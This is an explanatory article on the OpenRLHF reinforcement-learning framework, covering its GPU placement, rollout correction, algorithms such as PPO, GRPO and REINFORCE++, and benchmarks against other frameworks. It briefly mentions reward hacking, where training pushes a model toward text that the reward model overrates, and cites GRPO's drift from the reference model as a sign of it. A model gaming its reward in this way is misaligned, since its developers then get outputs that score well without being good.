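# OpenRLHF: an open-source framework for training language models with reinforcement learning

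## What is OpenRLHF, and how does it run a training step?

OpenRLHF is an open-source library for training large language models with reinforcement learning. Jian Hu leads the project, which went public in August 2023. A user supplies a language model, a set of prompts and some way of scoring answers. The library generates answers with the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, then repeats the cycle. Most of the underlying code comes from other open-source projects, which OpenRLHF joins into one program. Ray places the work on GPUs, vLLM generates the text, DeepSpeed updates the weights, and Hugging Face's Transformers library supplies the model definitions. Generating answers and training on them put very different loads on the same expensive hardware, and much of OpenRLHF's design follows from this difficulty.

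### Rewards and the four models

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward behaviour that gets higher rewards. OpenRLHF covers two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score thousands of new responses. RLHF suits tasks with no single right answer, such as summarising an article. However, the score is only an estimate of what people would choose, and training can push a language model toward odd text that the reward model overrates.

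In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running unit tests on code. RLHF normally starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training a reward model. According to OpenRLHF's *Quick Start*, RLVR users can skip both steps and begin with a Python function that returns the reward.

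The usual algorithm for RLHF, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs four networks. The actor is the language model being trained. The reward model scores its finished responses. The critic predicts the final reward from a partial response. PPO needs these predictions because the reward arrives only at the end, and the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) contributed to it. The reference model is a frozen copy of the actor from the start of training. The trainer compares the two and applies a KL penalty, which grows as the actor's token choices move away from the reference model's. Training changes only the actor and the critic. RLVR needs fewer networks. A checking program replaces the reward model, some algorithms don't use a critic, and setting the KL coefficient to zero in OpenRLHF removes the reference model.

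Earlier frameworks loaded all four networks onto the same GPUs. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *OpenRLHF* that this works poorly once models pass about 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one 70B network takes up 140 gigabytes and four take up 560, while GPUs typically held 80 each. The actor and critic also need several times their own size in extra memory for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, and generation needs a large cache. Spreading all of this over one shared set of GPUs leaves little memory for big batches, and small batches leave the GPUs underused. The 2024 design therefore gave each network its own GPUs.

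### One step, in order

Before the first step, Ray, a general system for running programs across many machines, reserves GPUs for each network and starts each one as a separate long-lived process. In Ray, such a process is called an "actor", which is unrelated to the actor that PPO trains. According to a 2025 post by the OpenRLHF team on the vLLM blog, one central process runs the cycle and sends the others their work. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries, found that eight use Ray. According to the survey, Ray can recover from crashed processes and share large batches between processes on one machine without copying them, but it is a heavy dependency that makes debugging harder.

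vLLM then generates the responses, or rollouts. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it needs stored values (the key–value cache) from every token before it. Nobody knows in advance how long a response will run, and software that reserves memory for the longest case leaves much of it empty. vLLM's paged attention hands out the cache in small blocks as the response grows. In a later paper under the same title, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRLHF*, put the remaining waste below 4%. Continuous batching deals with uneven lengths: when a short response ends, another request takes its slot at once. Along with the text, vLLM records the log-probability of each token it sampled, which the trainer may need later.

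Next, the reward model scores each response, the reference model computes how likely it would have been to generate the same tokens, and the critic makes its predictions. Each model processes the finished response in a single pass, so this step is much faster than generation. The trainer then subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and computes each token's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The exact formula for the advantage depends on the algorithm.

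DeepSpeed, a training library from Microsoft, now updates the actor and the critic. One batch of rollouts can feed several updates. In the example command that OpenRLHF publishes with its current release, vLLM answers 1,024 prompts and the trainer works through them 128 at a time, which makes eight updates. Three techniques let the training fit in memory:

- ZeRO-3 divides a network's weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs, which fetch each layer's weights from one another just before they need them.
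- Tensor parallelism splits the matrix calculations inside each layer across GPUs. Users of many industrial systems had to specify by hand, for each type of model, where the GPUs must exchange results. DeepSpeed's automatic version, AutoTP, works that out at run time.
- Ring attention splits one long sequence into chunks, one per GPU. The GPUs pass blocks of keys and values around a ring and calculate while the blocks travel. In OpenRLHF's *Sequence Parallelism (RingAttention)*, the developers advise it for sequences that one GPU cannot hold, typically above 8,000 tokens, and advise against it for shorter ones, where it only adds traffic.

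Finally, OpenRLHF sends the actor's new weights to vLLM so that the next batch of responses comes from the updated model. The trainer and vLLM split the network differently, so OpenRLHF regroups the pieces during the transfer. The weights move between GPUs through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. When the trainer and vLLM share a GPU, they can exchange memory directly through a CUDA feature called IPC.

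### Where the time goes

In 2024 Hu and colleagues timed these stages for 70B models on 32 Nvidia A800 GPUs. The actor, critic, reference and reward models had four GPUs each, and vLLM had the other 16. The last column of the table is derived from this allocation. The run took 4,488.5 seconds.

| Stage | Seconds | Share of the run | GPUs with work to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2,252.8 | 50.2% | 16 |
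| Weight transfer | 111.7 | 2.5% | 20 |
| Scoring | 323.4 | 7.2% | at most 16 |
| Training | 1,800.7 | 40.1% | 8 |

The stage times add up to the total, so the stages ran one after another. Even if each GPU in the last column was busy throughout its stage, only about 40% of the cluster's GPU time was used.

Generation took half the time in this run, but the same 2024 paper also reports a share of 80%, and the 2025 paper reports that it is often above 90%. These figures describe different workloads, and the 80% comes from profiling a much smaller model, LLaMA2 7B. The 70B run gave half the cluster to vLLM and a quarter to the two networks being trained, which made generation shorter and training longer. If vLLM had used eight GPUs instead of 16 and its speed had fallen in proportion, generation would have taken about two-thirds of the time.

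The figure of over 90% applies to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues don't break it down by stage, but their step times, which include training, are consistent with it. On eight H200 GPUs, a step with a 7B model took 16.0 seconds when responses could run to 1,000 tokens and 226.4 seconds when they could run to 8,000. For generation alone, Hugging Face estimated that one H100 running a 7B model would need about 3 minutes to write 512 responses of 2,000 tokens each, and 45 minutes if each were 32,000 tokens. RLVR also often drops the critic, which leaves one network to train instead of two. So 90% is plausible for long reasoning but a poor guide to ordinary RLHF with short answers. The project's current documentation still uses 80% as its general figure.

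### Three ways to share the GPUs

The 2024 run used separate placement, where each network keeps its own GPUs. Generation with vLLM and training with DeepSpeed alternate, so the GPUs for one sit idle during the other. The GPUs for the reference and reward models are idle the most. In the 70B run, those eight GPUs were in use 7% of the time. Separate placement scales and lets an operator match each group of GPUs to its task, but in OpenRLHF's *Performance Tuning* the developers now call it a fallback for very large models and clusters of mixed hardware.

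OpenRLHF's default is the hybrid engine, which puts everything back on the same GPUs and runs the programs in turn. During generation, vLLM fills most of the GPU memory, and DeepSpeed moves its data elsewhere. Then vLLM releases its memory, entering a state the developers call sleep mode, and DeepSpeed trains the model. When vLLM wakes, the example in its *sleep mode* documentation restores only the space for weights, loads the new weights, and then restores the key–value cache, so that peak memory use never exceeds the GPU's capacity.

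Hu and colleagues rejected this kind of colocation for the largest models in 2024. OpenRLHF can now free memory between phases, but model size still limits colocation. For eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each, OpenRLHF's *Hybrid Engine* suggests letting vLLM use 60% of GPU memory with an 8B model and 40% with a 34B model, and using separate GPUs for models of 70B or more.

In the hybrid engine, every GPU takes part in both generation and training, but the system still loses time at the end of each generation phase, when most responses are complete and a few long ones delay the batch. Hugging Face notes that responses to a single prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and training cannot start until the last one is complete.

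Asynchronous training removes that wait. vLLM gets its own GPUs again and keeps generating, while the trainer draws finished responses from a queue. Neither side idles unless the other falls far behind. Because vLLM keeps generating, its sleep mode can't be used, and the colocation option applies only to the networks that DeepSpeed runs. With partial rollout enabled, vLLM pauses responses in progress when new weights arrive, swaps the weights and continues, so a single response can begin under one version of the actor and end under the next.

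OpenRLHF's advice on speed isn't quite consistent. The hybrid engine guide says colocation gives "typically the best throughput", while the tuning guide recommends asynchronous training for maximum throughput. Both can be true, since colocation makes good use of a small, fixed set of GPUs and asynchronous training gains most where responses are long and vary in length. The developers of AReaL, another library, say in *Asynchronous RL* that synchronous training typically runs at half the speed of asynchronous training. But OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* advises users to confirm first that a run converges synchronously, and to avoid asynchronous mode for small models, short responses or rare rewards.

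### Stale rollouts and their correction

The warning is about stale data. The trainer keeps updating the actor while a response waits in the queue, so by the time the response is used, it comes from an older version of the actor. The default queue holds one batch, which makes the lag about one step, and a deeper queue makes it longer. The basic update rule assumes that the current actor generated the responses, but data from an older version contains too many of the tokens that were more likely under that version and too few of those that are more likely now.

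Even when the generating program's weights are up to date, its probabilities differ slightly from the training program's because the two use different GPU code and sometimes different numerical precision, according to the documentation of verl, a framework begun at ByteDance. This difference also affects the hybrid engine, and OpenRLHF's standard colocated recipe for maths turns the correction on.

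The correction is importance sampling. For each token the trainer computes a ratio:

w = exp(log p_trainer − log p_vLLM)

Here p_trainer is the probability that the trainer's copy of the actor gives the token, and p_vLLM is the one vLLM recorded when it sampled it. The ratio then weights the token's contribution to the update. A token that the trainer's copy finds twice as likely as vLLM did counts double. (PPO has a ratio of its own, between the actor before and after an update; this one is additional.)

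Very large or very small ratios make training erratic, so OpenRLHF limits them, by default to between 0.5 and 5.0. If vLLM sampled a token with probability 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.02, the ratio is 0.2, which is below the lower limit. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) raises the token's weight to 0.5, while ICEPOP drops the token by setting its weight to zero. A third method takes the geometric mean of the ratios over a whole response and masks the response if the mean falls outside the limits. The developers suggest ICEPOP for reasoning tasks and for partial rollouts.

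In version 0.10.2, which OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* covers, users choose a correction method by name with `is_correction_type`. Version 0.11.2 (October 2026) replaces that option with three settings. `is_correction_level` selects token or whole sequence, `is_correction_mode` selects mask or clip (clip works only at the token level), and `is_correction_gating` selects the quantity that the limits apply to. That quantity can be the ratio or, now, one of two measures of divergence between the trainer's and vLLM's probabilities for the sampled token.

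### The agent interface

So far each prompt has had one response and one reward. An agent instead works over several turns, for example by writing code, reading the error message, and trying again. OpenRLHF runs both kinds of task through one interface. OpenRLHF's *Design Paradigm* describes three choices, each of which can be changed without rewriting the others: how the model gathers experience (in one turn or several), which algorithm trains the model on it, and whether generation and training alternate or overlap.

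For a single-turn task, the user can write one Python function, `reward_func`. It receives the full texts, the prompts and the correct answers, and returns a reward for each response, along with a score that an optional filter can use to discard prompts. Despite its name, the `--reward.remote_url` option accepts the path of the local file containing this function as well as the web address of a reward server.

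A multi-turn task needs two functions. `reset()` receives the prompt and returns the opening text. `step()` receives the model's latest output and returns a reward, a score, the environment's feedback and a flag that marks the end of the episode. In a coding task, `step()` might run the tests and return the error messages. OpenRLHF adds the feedback to the context and generates the next turn, repeating this until the flag is true.

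OpenRLHF stores the whole exchange as token numbers and never rebuilds it from text, a rule known as token-in, token-out. This matters because several token sequences can spell the same text. Suppose the model wrote "hello" as two tokens, "he" and "llo". A training loop that saves the conversation as text and tokenises it again may get the single token "hello". The trainer then adjusts the probability of a token the model never chose instead of the two it did. The fault is hard to spot because the program doesn't crash. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) lists unexplained jumps in the loss among the symptoms. The developers of rLLM, another framework for training agents, report that tokens 53122 and 316 came back as 393 and 30002, and they blame such swaps for collapsing rewards.

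`step()` receives a text copy of the tokens because tools such as test runners and calculators need text, but training uses the stored token IDs. OpenRLHF also includes a small server that imitates OpenAI's chat interface, so existing agent software can exchange ordinary messages with the model while the server records the tokens.

Agents that edit their own history are still hard to train. When the context fills up, many long-running coding agents replace dozens of old turns with a short summary, and the model then continues a conversation it never had in that form. Hugging Face describes a workaround that treats everything up to the last edit as a fixed prompt and trains only on what follows, which can leave a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands.

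## Which algorithms does OpenRLHF run, and how does REINFORCE++ work?

Once the rollouts have rewards, the algorithm determines how far to raise or lower the probability of each token. OpenRLHF currently offers seven algorithms: PPO (the default), RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, REINFORCE++, REINFORCE++-baseline and FlashREINFORCE. The `--algo.advantage.estimator` setting switches between them, because most differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

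The library can also train on preference data without generating rollouts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the frozen reference model. As *Overview of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains, DPO needs no reward model or critic, so a run looks much like ordinary fine-tuning. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad. The 2024 OpenRLHF paper lists both methods, but the current feature list has DPO and two variants, IPO and cDPO, without KTO.

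In 2024 Hu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on LLaMA2 7B, with GPT-4 judging the answers to 160 prompts. PPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 63.5% of the time and DPO 60.1%. Each figure has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the difference is too small to show which method is better.

### The PPO objective

Let s be a token's probability under the current actor, divided by its probability under the actor as it stood before this round of updates. Let A be the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

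min(s × A, clip(s, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A)

The clip function keeps s between 1 − c and 1 + c, and OpenRLHF sets c to 0.2 by default. At the first update, s is 1 for every token, so nothing is clipped and the advantage alone determines how strongly PPO pushes each token's probability up or down. If a token's advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% more likely than before, so PPO stops increasing its probability. If the advantage is negative, PPO stops decreasing the probability once the token is 20% less likely. This limits how much one lucky response can change the model.

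RLOO, GRPO and both forms of REINFORCE++ keep this objective and change only where A comes from.

### Five formulas for the advantage

PPO gets the advantage from the critic. Write V(t) for the critic's prediction at token t and r(t) for the reward there, which is zero apart from the KL penalty until the last token. The surprise at token t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

and the advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

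A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

OpenRLHF sets γ and λ to 1 by default. The intermediate predictions then cancel, and A(t) is the reward still to come minus the critic's prediction of it. Lowering λ to 0.95 makes A(t) depend mostly on the next 20 or so tokens, with the critic's predictions used in place of the rewards after that.

The other algorithms drop the critic and compare each response with other responses. In the formulas below, r is the reward of one response, and that response's group is the k responses to the same prompt. The formulas omit a tiny constant that GRPO and REINFORCE++ add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

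- **RLOO:** A = r − (mean reward of the other k − 1 responses in the group)
- **GRPO:** A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)
- **REINFORCE++:** A = (r′ − batch mean of r′) / (batch standard deviation of r′), where r′ is the reward minus the KL penalty from this token to the end
- **REINFORCE++-baseline:** first A′ = r − group mean, then A = (A′ − batch mean of A′) / (batch standard deviation of A′)

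Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division.

REINFORCE dates from 1992 and scales each update by the reward. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added PPO's clipping and KL penalty, and standardised the advantages over the whole training batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. The 2024 OpenRLHF paper had already listed this standardisation among the tricks that stabilise PPO. REINFORCE++ is close to PPO with those tricks but no critic.

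An appendix to the REINFORCE++ paper contradicts the paper's main formula. It gives the last token the whole advantage and every earlier token zero, which, taken literally, would train the model only on the last token of each answer. The appendix most likely describes the reward, which is assigned at the last token. With γ at 1, that reward counts in full toward the advantage of every earlier token, as the main formula requires.

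### A worked example

Suppose a batch has two prompts with eight responses each. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The model gets one of eight right on the hard prompt and four of eight on the easier one. Leaving out the KL penalty, the advantages are:

| Algorithm | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong | Easier, correct | Easier, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
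| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1.48 | −0.67 | 1.48 | −0.67 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 2.06 | −0.29 | 1.18 | −1.18 |

For GRPO, the hard prompt's mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation 0.331, so the correct answer gets 0.875 / 0.331 = 2.65. REINFORCE++-baseline starts from the same 0.875 but divides by 0.424, the deviation of all 16 centred rewards. (Some software divides by k − 1 when it computes a deviation, which makes GRPO's figures slightly smaller.)

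The last row is the RLOO row multiplied by 2.06. Whenever all groups are the same size, REINFORCE++-baseline's advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by a single number for the whole batch. Adam, OpenRLHF's default optimizer, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so any practical difference between the two methods must come from changes in that number between batches or from how they handle the KL penalty.

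Plain REINFORCE++ has no baseline for each prompt's difficulty, and it couldn't compute one with one response per prompt, because a single response isn't enough to show that the first prompt is hard. Each failure on the hard prompt is penalized by 0.67, compared with 0.29 under the baseline variant. This makes individual updates noisier, but it doesn't push the model in a wrong direction over many batches, because subtracting a fixed number from the rewards leaves the average update unchanged. Using one response per prompt also means that the same number of responses covers more prompts.

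Hu and colleagues recommend plain REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt for general chat, and the baseline variant for hard reasoning and tool use. In tool use, many prompts produce only failed responses. The baseline variant subtracts the group mean, which gives these responses zero advantage, while plain REINFORCE++ makes all of them less likely. For the plain version, Hu and colleagues also recommend rewards of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Standardising makes the two scales identical, so the choice can matter only through the KL penalty, whose relative weight halves when the gap between rewards doubles.

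### Three estimates of the KL penalty

The exact KL divergence between the actor and the reference model is an average over everything the actor might write, so trainers estimate it from the tokens the actor did write. If the actor gave a token probability p and the reference model gave it q, the usual estimators are:

| Estimator | Value | Pull on the token when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(p/q) | 1 |
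| k2 | ½ (log(p/q))² | log(p/q) |
| k3 | q/p − 1 − log(q/p) | 1 − q/p |

k3 is a good way to measure the divergence. Like k1, it averages to the true divergence, but it is never negative, whereas k1 is negative for any token to which the actor gives a lower probability than the reference model does. When the estimate is used as a loss term, however, training follows its slope, not its value. The last column gives that slope, and a positive number lowers the token's probability.

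k1 fails as a loss: its pull is the same whatever the reference model thinks, and it averages out to nothing. k2 has exactly the slope of the true divergence, which is why Hu and colleagues chose it for REINFORCE++-baseline. k3, which GRPO uses, follows the slope of the divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the actor. Its pull is also lopsided. For a token with p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, k2 pulls with a strength of 4.6 and k3 with 99. If the two probabilities are swapped, k2 still pulls with 4.6 but k3 with only 0.99. Rare tokens can therefore dominate an update under k3.

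Plain REINFORCE++ avoids the problem by subtracting k1 from the reward, where the trainer uses only its value. OpenRLHF's guide likewise recommends using k1 in the reward and k2 or k3 as a loss. The argument for k2 is sound, but it may matter little in practice, because OpenRLHF's standard maths recipe uses k2 with a coefficient of 0.00001, a thousandth of the library's default.

Other libraries don't always follow the paper here. Swift, another training library, puts the KL penalty into the reward in its version of the baseline variant, according to its *REINFORCE++* guide. Results published under the same name can therefore come from slightly different algorithms.

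### The case against GRPO

Hu and colleagues say GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is biased, unstable and prone to overfitting, and they offer a proof of the bias. They model each reward as the prompt's true average plus random noise ε, drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread σ for every response. Ideally the advantage would equal ε, but they show that GRPO's advantage does not, even on average, for two reasons. The group mean includes the response itself, which shrinks the numerator to (1 − 1/k)ε on average in a group of k responses. An unusual reward also increases the group's standard deviation, so GRPO divides that response's numerator by a larger number.

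The algebra is right, but REINFORCE++ fails the same test. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation σ turns ε into ε/σ, however large the batch, and that equals ε only if σ is 1. The baseline variant also subtracts the mean of a small group, so with eight responses per group it keeps the factor of 7/8. Neither matters much, because a factor common to every response only changes the step size. A fairer test is whether the advantage is proportional to ε. GRPO fails that test too, because its divisor depends on the response being scored. In REINFORCE++, a large batch makes this dependence negligible.

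The proof assumes that rewards have the same spread for every prompt, which leaves out what is probably the larger effect. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.33 at a success rate of one in eight and 0.5 at one in two. Even with unlimited responses, GRPO would therefore give the hard prompt in the example about 1.5 times the weight that REINFORCE++-baseline gives it, relative to the easier one. A prompt that the model solves seven times out of eight gets the same extra weight. As a result, GRPO does not strictly maximise the average reward. Whether that is a flaw depends on the task, since some users may want extra weight on rare successes.

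GRPO magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the group's standard deviation, but its advantages stay bounded. The REINFORCE++ paper says that they explode when a group's rewards are similar, because the deviation approaches zero. With k responses, however, a standardised value never exceeds √(k − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight, and the hard prompt above already reaches that limit. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. But if a reward model scores seven responses 0.50 and the eighth 0.51, GRPO gives the eighth about the same advantage as the only correct answer to a maths problem. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does, would keep that gap small. This is a good argument for REINFORCE++ with learned reward models, whose scores are noisy, but a weak one with 0/1 checks, where a difference always means that one answer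 passed and another failed.

The overfitting argument is that GRPO rewards a response for scoring higher than the other responses to the same prompt, not for being good in absolute terms. RLOO and REINFORCE++-baseline also subtract a group average, so they do the same.

### Experiments by the algorithm's authors

Hu and colleagues ran their comparisons in OpenRLHF. They give no error bars and don't say how many random seeds they used, which makes small differences in the results hard to interpret.

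For chat, the REINFORCE++ paper reports training a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preference pairs. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8, ReMax (which uses the model's single most likely answer as its baseline) 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. REINFORCE++ about matched GRPO while using one response per prompt instead of four, which is useful for anyone short of computing power. The paper also reports that GRPO drifted further from the reference model and calls this a sign of reward hacking, but GRPO scored no worse on the benchmark.

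In one experiment, models were trained on just the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and tested on the 2025 problems. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training problems and REINFORCE++ scored 71.0%. On the 2025 problems, GRPO scored 0.0% with one attempt and 0.4% with sixteen, while REINFORCE++ scored 2.5% and 40.0%.

The one-attempt gap is less than one problem in 30. The sixteen-attempt score of 40.0 is exactly sixteen times the one-attempt score of 2.5, which is the highest value possible. If both scores come from the same attempts, the model never solved any problem twice. That is possible but unlikely, so the 40.0 needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The training scores do suggest that GRPO memorised the small set faster.

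On Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles that get harder as the number of characters grows, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7. GRPO did about as well with two or three characters but scored lower with four or more. When both were used to train a Qwen2.5-Math base model on the MATH dataset, REINFORCE++ scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.0 to 19.0) and AMC 2023 (60.5 to 59.2), while GRPO scored higher on MATH's own test problems (73.0 to 72.0).

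The baseline variant was tested on tool use, with a 7B Qwen2.5 base model learning to solve contest problems by running Python. It averaged 24.10 across five contests, with 32 attempts per problem, against 22.58 for GRPO and 21.85 for PPO. AIME 2025 accounts for about 70% of the lead over GRPO. On the other four contests the lead averages 0.6 points, and GRPO is ahead on AIME 2024. The REINFORCE++ paper attributes the result to the combination of the group mean, the batch-wide standard deviation and the k2 loss, so the test can't show what the standard deviation contributes. The test also didn't include RLOO, the closest relative of the baseline variant.

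### Evidence from other studies

Hu and colleagues cite three later studies in support. The most substantial is ScaleRL, by Khatri and colleagues (2025), which compared batch-level and prompt-level normalisation in training runs of about 16,000 GPU-hours each. Hu and colleagues quote it as finding the batch-level method "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance". This supports normalising across the batch but suggests that the gain is small. DLER, a 2025 study of models trained to give shorter answers, is more favourable. It found that when the trainer cut off long responses, accuracy declined with prompt-level normalisation but held steady with batch-level normalisation.

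The third is the study behind LitePPO, which combines a group mean with a batch-wide deviation. It also found the batch-wide deviation better, but Jian Hu is one of its authors, so it is not fully independent. It supports the baseline variant more than plain REINFORCE++, because it reported that using the batch mean as the baseline was unstable.

OpenRLHF also credits two projects from early 2025, Logic-RL and PRIME, with showing that REINFORCE++ trains more stably than GRPO and faster than PPO. The speed advantage is unsurprising because REINFORCE++ has no critic to train, and it doesn't indicate which algorithm produces the better model. The French company Mistral trained its reasoning model, Magistral, with a method that OpenRLHF calls "quite similar" to REINFORCE++-baseline. This is evidence that the approach works at an industrial lab, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

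Hu's later work weakens the case for dividing by any standard deviation. FlashREINFORCE, which OpenRLHF has supported since September 2026, is meant for asynchronous training of agents. It takes one response per prompt, subtracts the batch mean without dividing, and discards any response whose token probabilities have shifted too far since vLLM generated it. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the batch mean with a group mean on a 1.5B model, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. The batch-mean run used 128 prompts with one response each, and the group-mean run used 32 prompts with four each. The batch mean was ahead by an average of 0.43 points over 30 evaluations, but the group mean was ahead by 0.22 over the last seven. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.8 points by which scores typically moved between checkpoints, so the choice of baseline made no visible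 difference.

The same paper describes a risk of using a batch mean. Failed responses are often longer than successful ones, so if every token in the batch counts equally, the failures outweigh the successes. When Hu and colleagues switched a tool-use run to that weighting, the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens within about 150 updates, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%. Giving each response equal weight kept the run stable. OpenRLHF weights tokens equally by default, so users of plain REINFORCE++ have reason to watch response lengths or change `--actor.loss_agg_mode`. The risk is smaller with a group mean, as long as responses to the same prompt have similar lengths.

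Some developers have gone back to using a critic instead. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, describes a method that takes one response per prompt and uses a trained value model to supply the baseline for difficulty. Its developers report that it consistently beat GRPO and its variants on coding and reasoning benchmarks, and they used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

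## How does OpenRLHF compare with TRL, DeepSpeed-Chat, NeMo-Aligner and verl?

Most of OpenRLHF's algorithms are also available in other frameworks. GRPO, for example, also runs in TRL, verl and NVIDIA's NeMo RL. So the choice between frameworks depends more on how well each one uses its GPUs, how large a model it can train, and how hard its code is to change.

### Designs and current status

TRL is Hugging Face's general library for training language models after pretraining. DeepSpeed-Chat is an RLHF system from the developers of DeepSpeed, and NeMo-Aligner was NVIDIA's first RLHF toolkit. In the table, FSDP is PyTorch's built-in counterpart to ZeRO-3, Megatron is NVIDIA's library for splitting very large models across GPUs, and SGLang is a generation engine that competes with vLLM.

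| Framework | Placement | Generation | Training | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | Shared or separate GPUs | vLLM | DeepSpeed | Active, with an asynchronous mode |
| TRL | Shared or separate GPUs | vLLM or Transformers | FSDP or DeepSpeed | Active, with an experimental asynchronous trainer |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All models on the same GPUs | DeepSpeed's own hybrid engine | DeepSpeed | Engine still in use, status of the rest unclear |
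| NeMo-Aligner | Two groups of GPUs | Megatron, or TensorRT-LLM | Megatron | Archived |
| NeMo RL | Shared or separate GPUs | vLLM, SGLang or Megatron | PyTorch or Megatron | Active, with an asynchronous mode |
| verl | The user decides | vLLM or SGLang | FSDP or Megatron | Active, with two asynchronous modes |

TRL only recently gained asynchronous training. In March 2026 Hugging Face wrote that TRL's GRPO trainer still ran generation, scoring and updating in one blocking call. The new AsyncGRPOTrainer separates generation from the weight update, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. It was experimental in version 1.3.0, and Hugging Face's *Asynchronous GRPO* recommends that anyone who needs a missing feature copy the repository and adapt the trainer. The ordinary GRPO, RLOO and DPO trainers are part of what Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* calls the stable surface.

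NVIDIA stopped maintaining NeMo-Aligner in May 2025, archived it that November, and directs users to its replacement, NeMo RL. NeMo RL resembles OpenRLHF more than NeMo-Aligner did, since it uses Ray and can generate with vLLM. NVIDIA used it to train its Nemotron 3 models. However, it isn't a complete substitute, because the algorithms listed for version 0.6.0 (April 2026) include GRPO, DAPO and DPO but not PPO.

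DeepSpeed-Chat's hybrid engine is also still in use. In mid-2026 a DeepSpeed developer used it to build a new distillation trainer, described in DeepSpeed's *Add OPSD trainer, hybrid-engine rollout, and end-to-end entry point*. The trainer uses Hugging Face's ordinary generation code for Qwen and other models that the engine doesn't support. Limited model support was already a complaint in 2024.

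The frameworks differ most in the size of model they can train. In a 2024 feature table, Hu and colleagues listed full PPO training at 70B as supported in OpenRLHF, "limited" in DeepSpeed-Chat and unsupported in TRL. At the time, TRL saved memory by merging the actor and critic or by training only small adapters. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes training Nemotron 4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B on up to a thousand GPUs. verl's developers tested models of up to 70B in their first paper, and verl's Megatron backend allows for larger ones.

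It is harder to judge how easy the frameworks are to modify, and the developers of verl and OpenRLHF each call the other framework rigid. Sheng, Wu and colleagues introduced verl in *HybridFlow* (2024) and argued that earlier systems, including OpenRLHF, had no central control, so changing how one model exchanged data meant editing the code of every model connected to it. In verl, one central program describes the whole training cycle. PPO takes eight lines, and Safe-RLHF, a variant with an extra model that scores safety, takes five more. OpenRLHF has since moved to a central process as well. In 2025, Hu and colleagues described verl as tightly coupled and hard for newcomers to learn.

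### Tests against DeepSpeed-Chat and TRL

In 2024 Hu and colleagues trained LLaMA2 models with PPO on 1,024 prompts, using Nvidia A800 GPUs. They tuned DeepSpeed-Chat first and fixed bugs that had stopped its hybrid engine from running LLaMA2.

| Model | GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat (seconds) | OpenRLHF (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 855.09 | 471.11 | 1.82 |
| 13B | 32 | 1,528.93 | 608.93 | 2.51 |
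| 34B | 32 | 3,634.98 | 1,526.40 | 2.38 |
| 70B | 32 | 10,407.00 | 4,488.53 | 2.32 |

OpenRLHF's lead has different causes at different model sizes. At 7B, faster generation accounts for 327 of the 384 seconds saved. OpenRLHF's training stage was slower than DeepSpeed-Chat's, at 171 seconds against 126, probably because only eight of its 16 GPUs were used for training. At 70B, OpenRLHF saved 1,963 seconds in training, 1,690 in scoring, 1,220 in generation and 1,046 in moving weights. DeepSpeed-Chat had all four models on the same GPUs and kept the weights of the reward and reference models in CPU memory, which slows scoring. Much of the advantage at 70B therefore came from relieving a memory shortage, and it would probably shrink on GPUs with more memory.

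In 2025 Hu and colleagues reported a larger lead over DeepSpeed-Chat, with OpenRLHF taking 236.8 seconds against 855.09, or 3.6 times as fast. DeepSpeed-Chat's time matches the 2024 result for the 7B model to the hundredth of a second. Two separate runs would almost never agree that closely, so Hu and colleagues most likely reused the old baseline instead of timing DeepSpeed-Chat as it stood in 2025. If the hardware was also the same, OpenRLHF doubled its own speed in a year.

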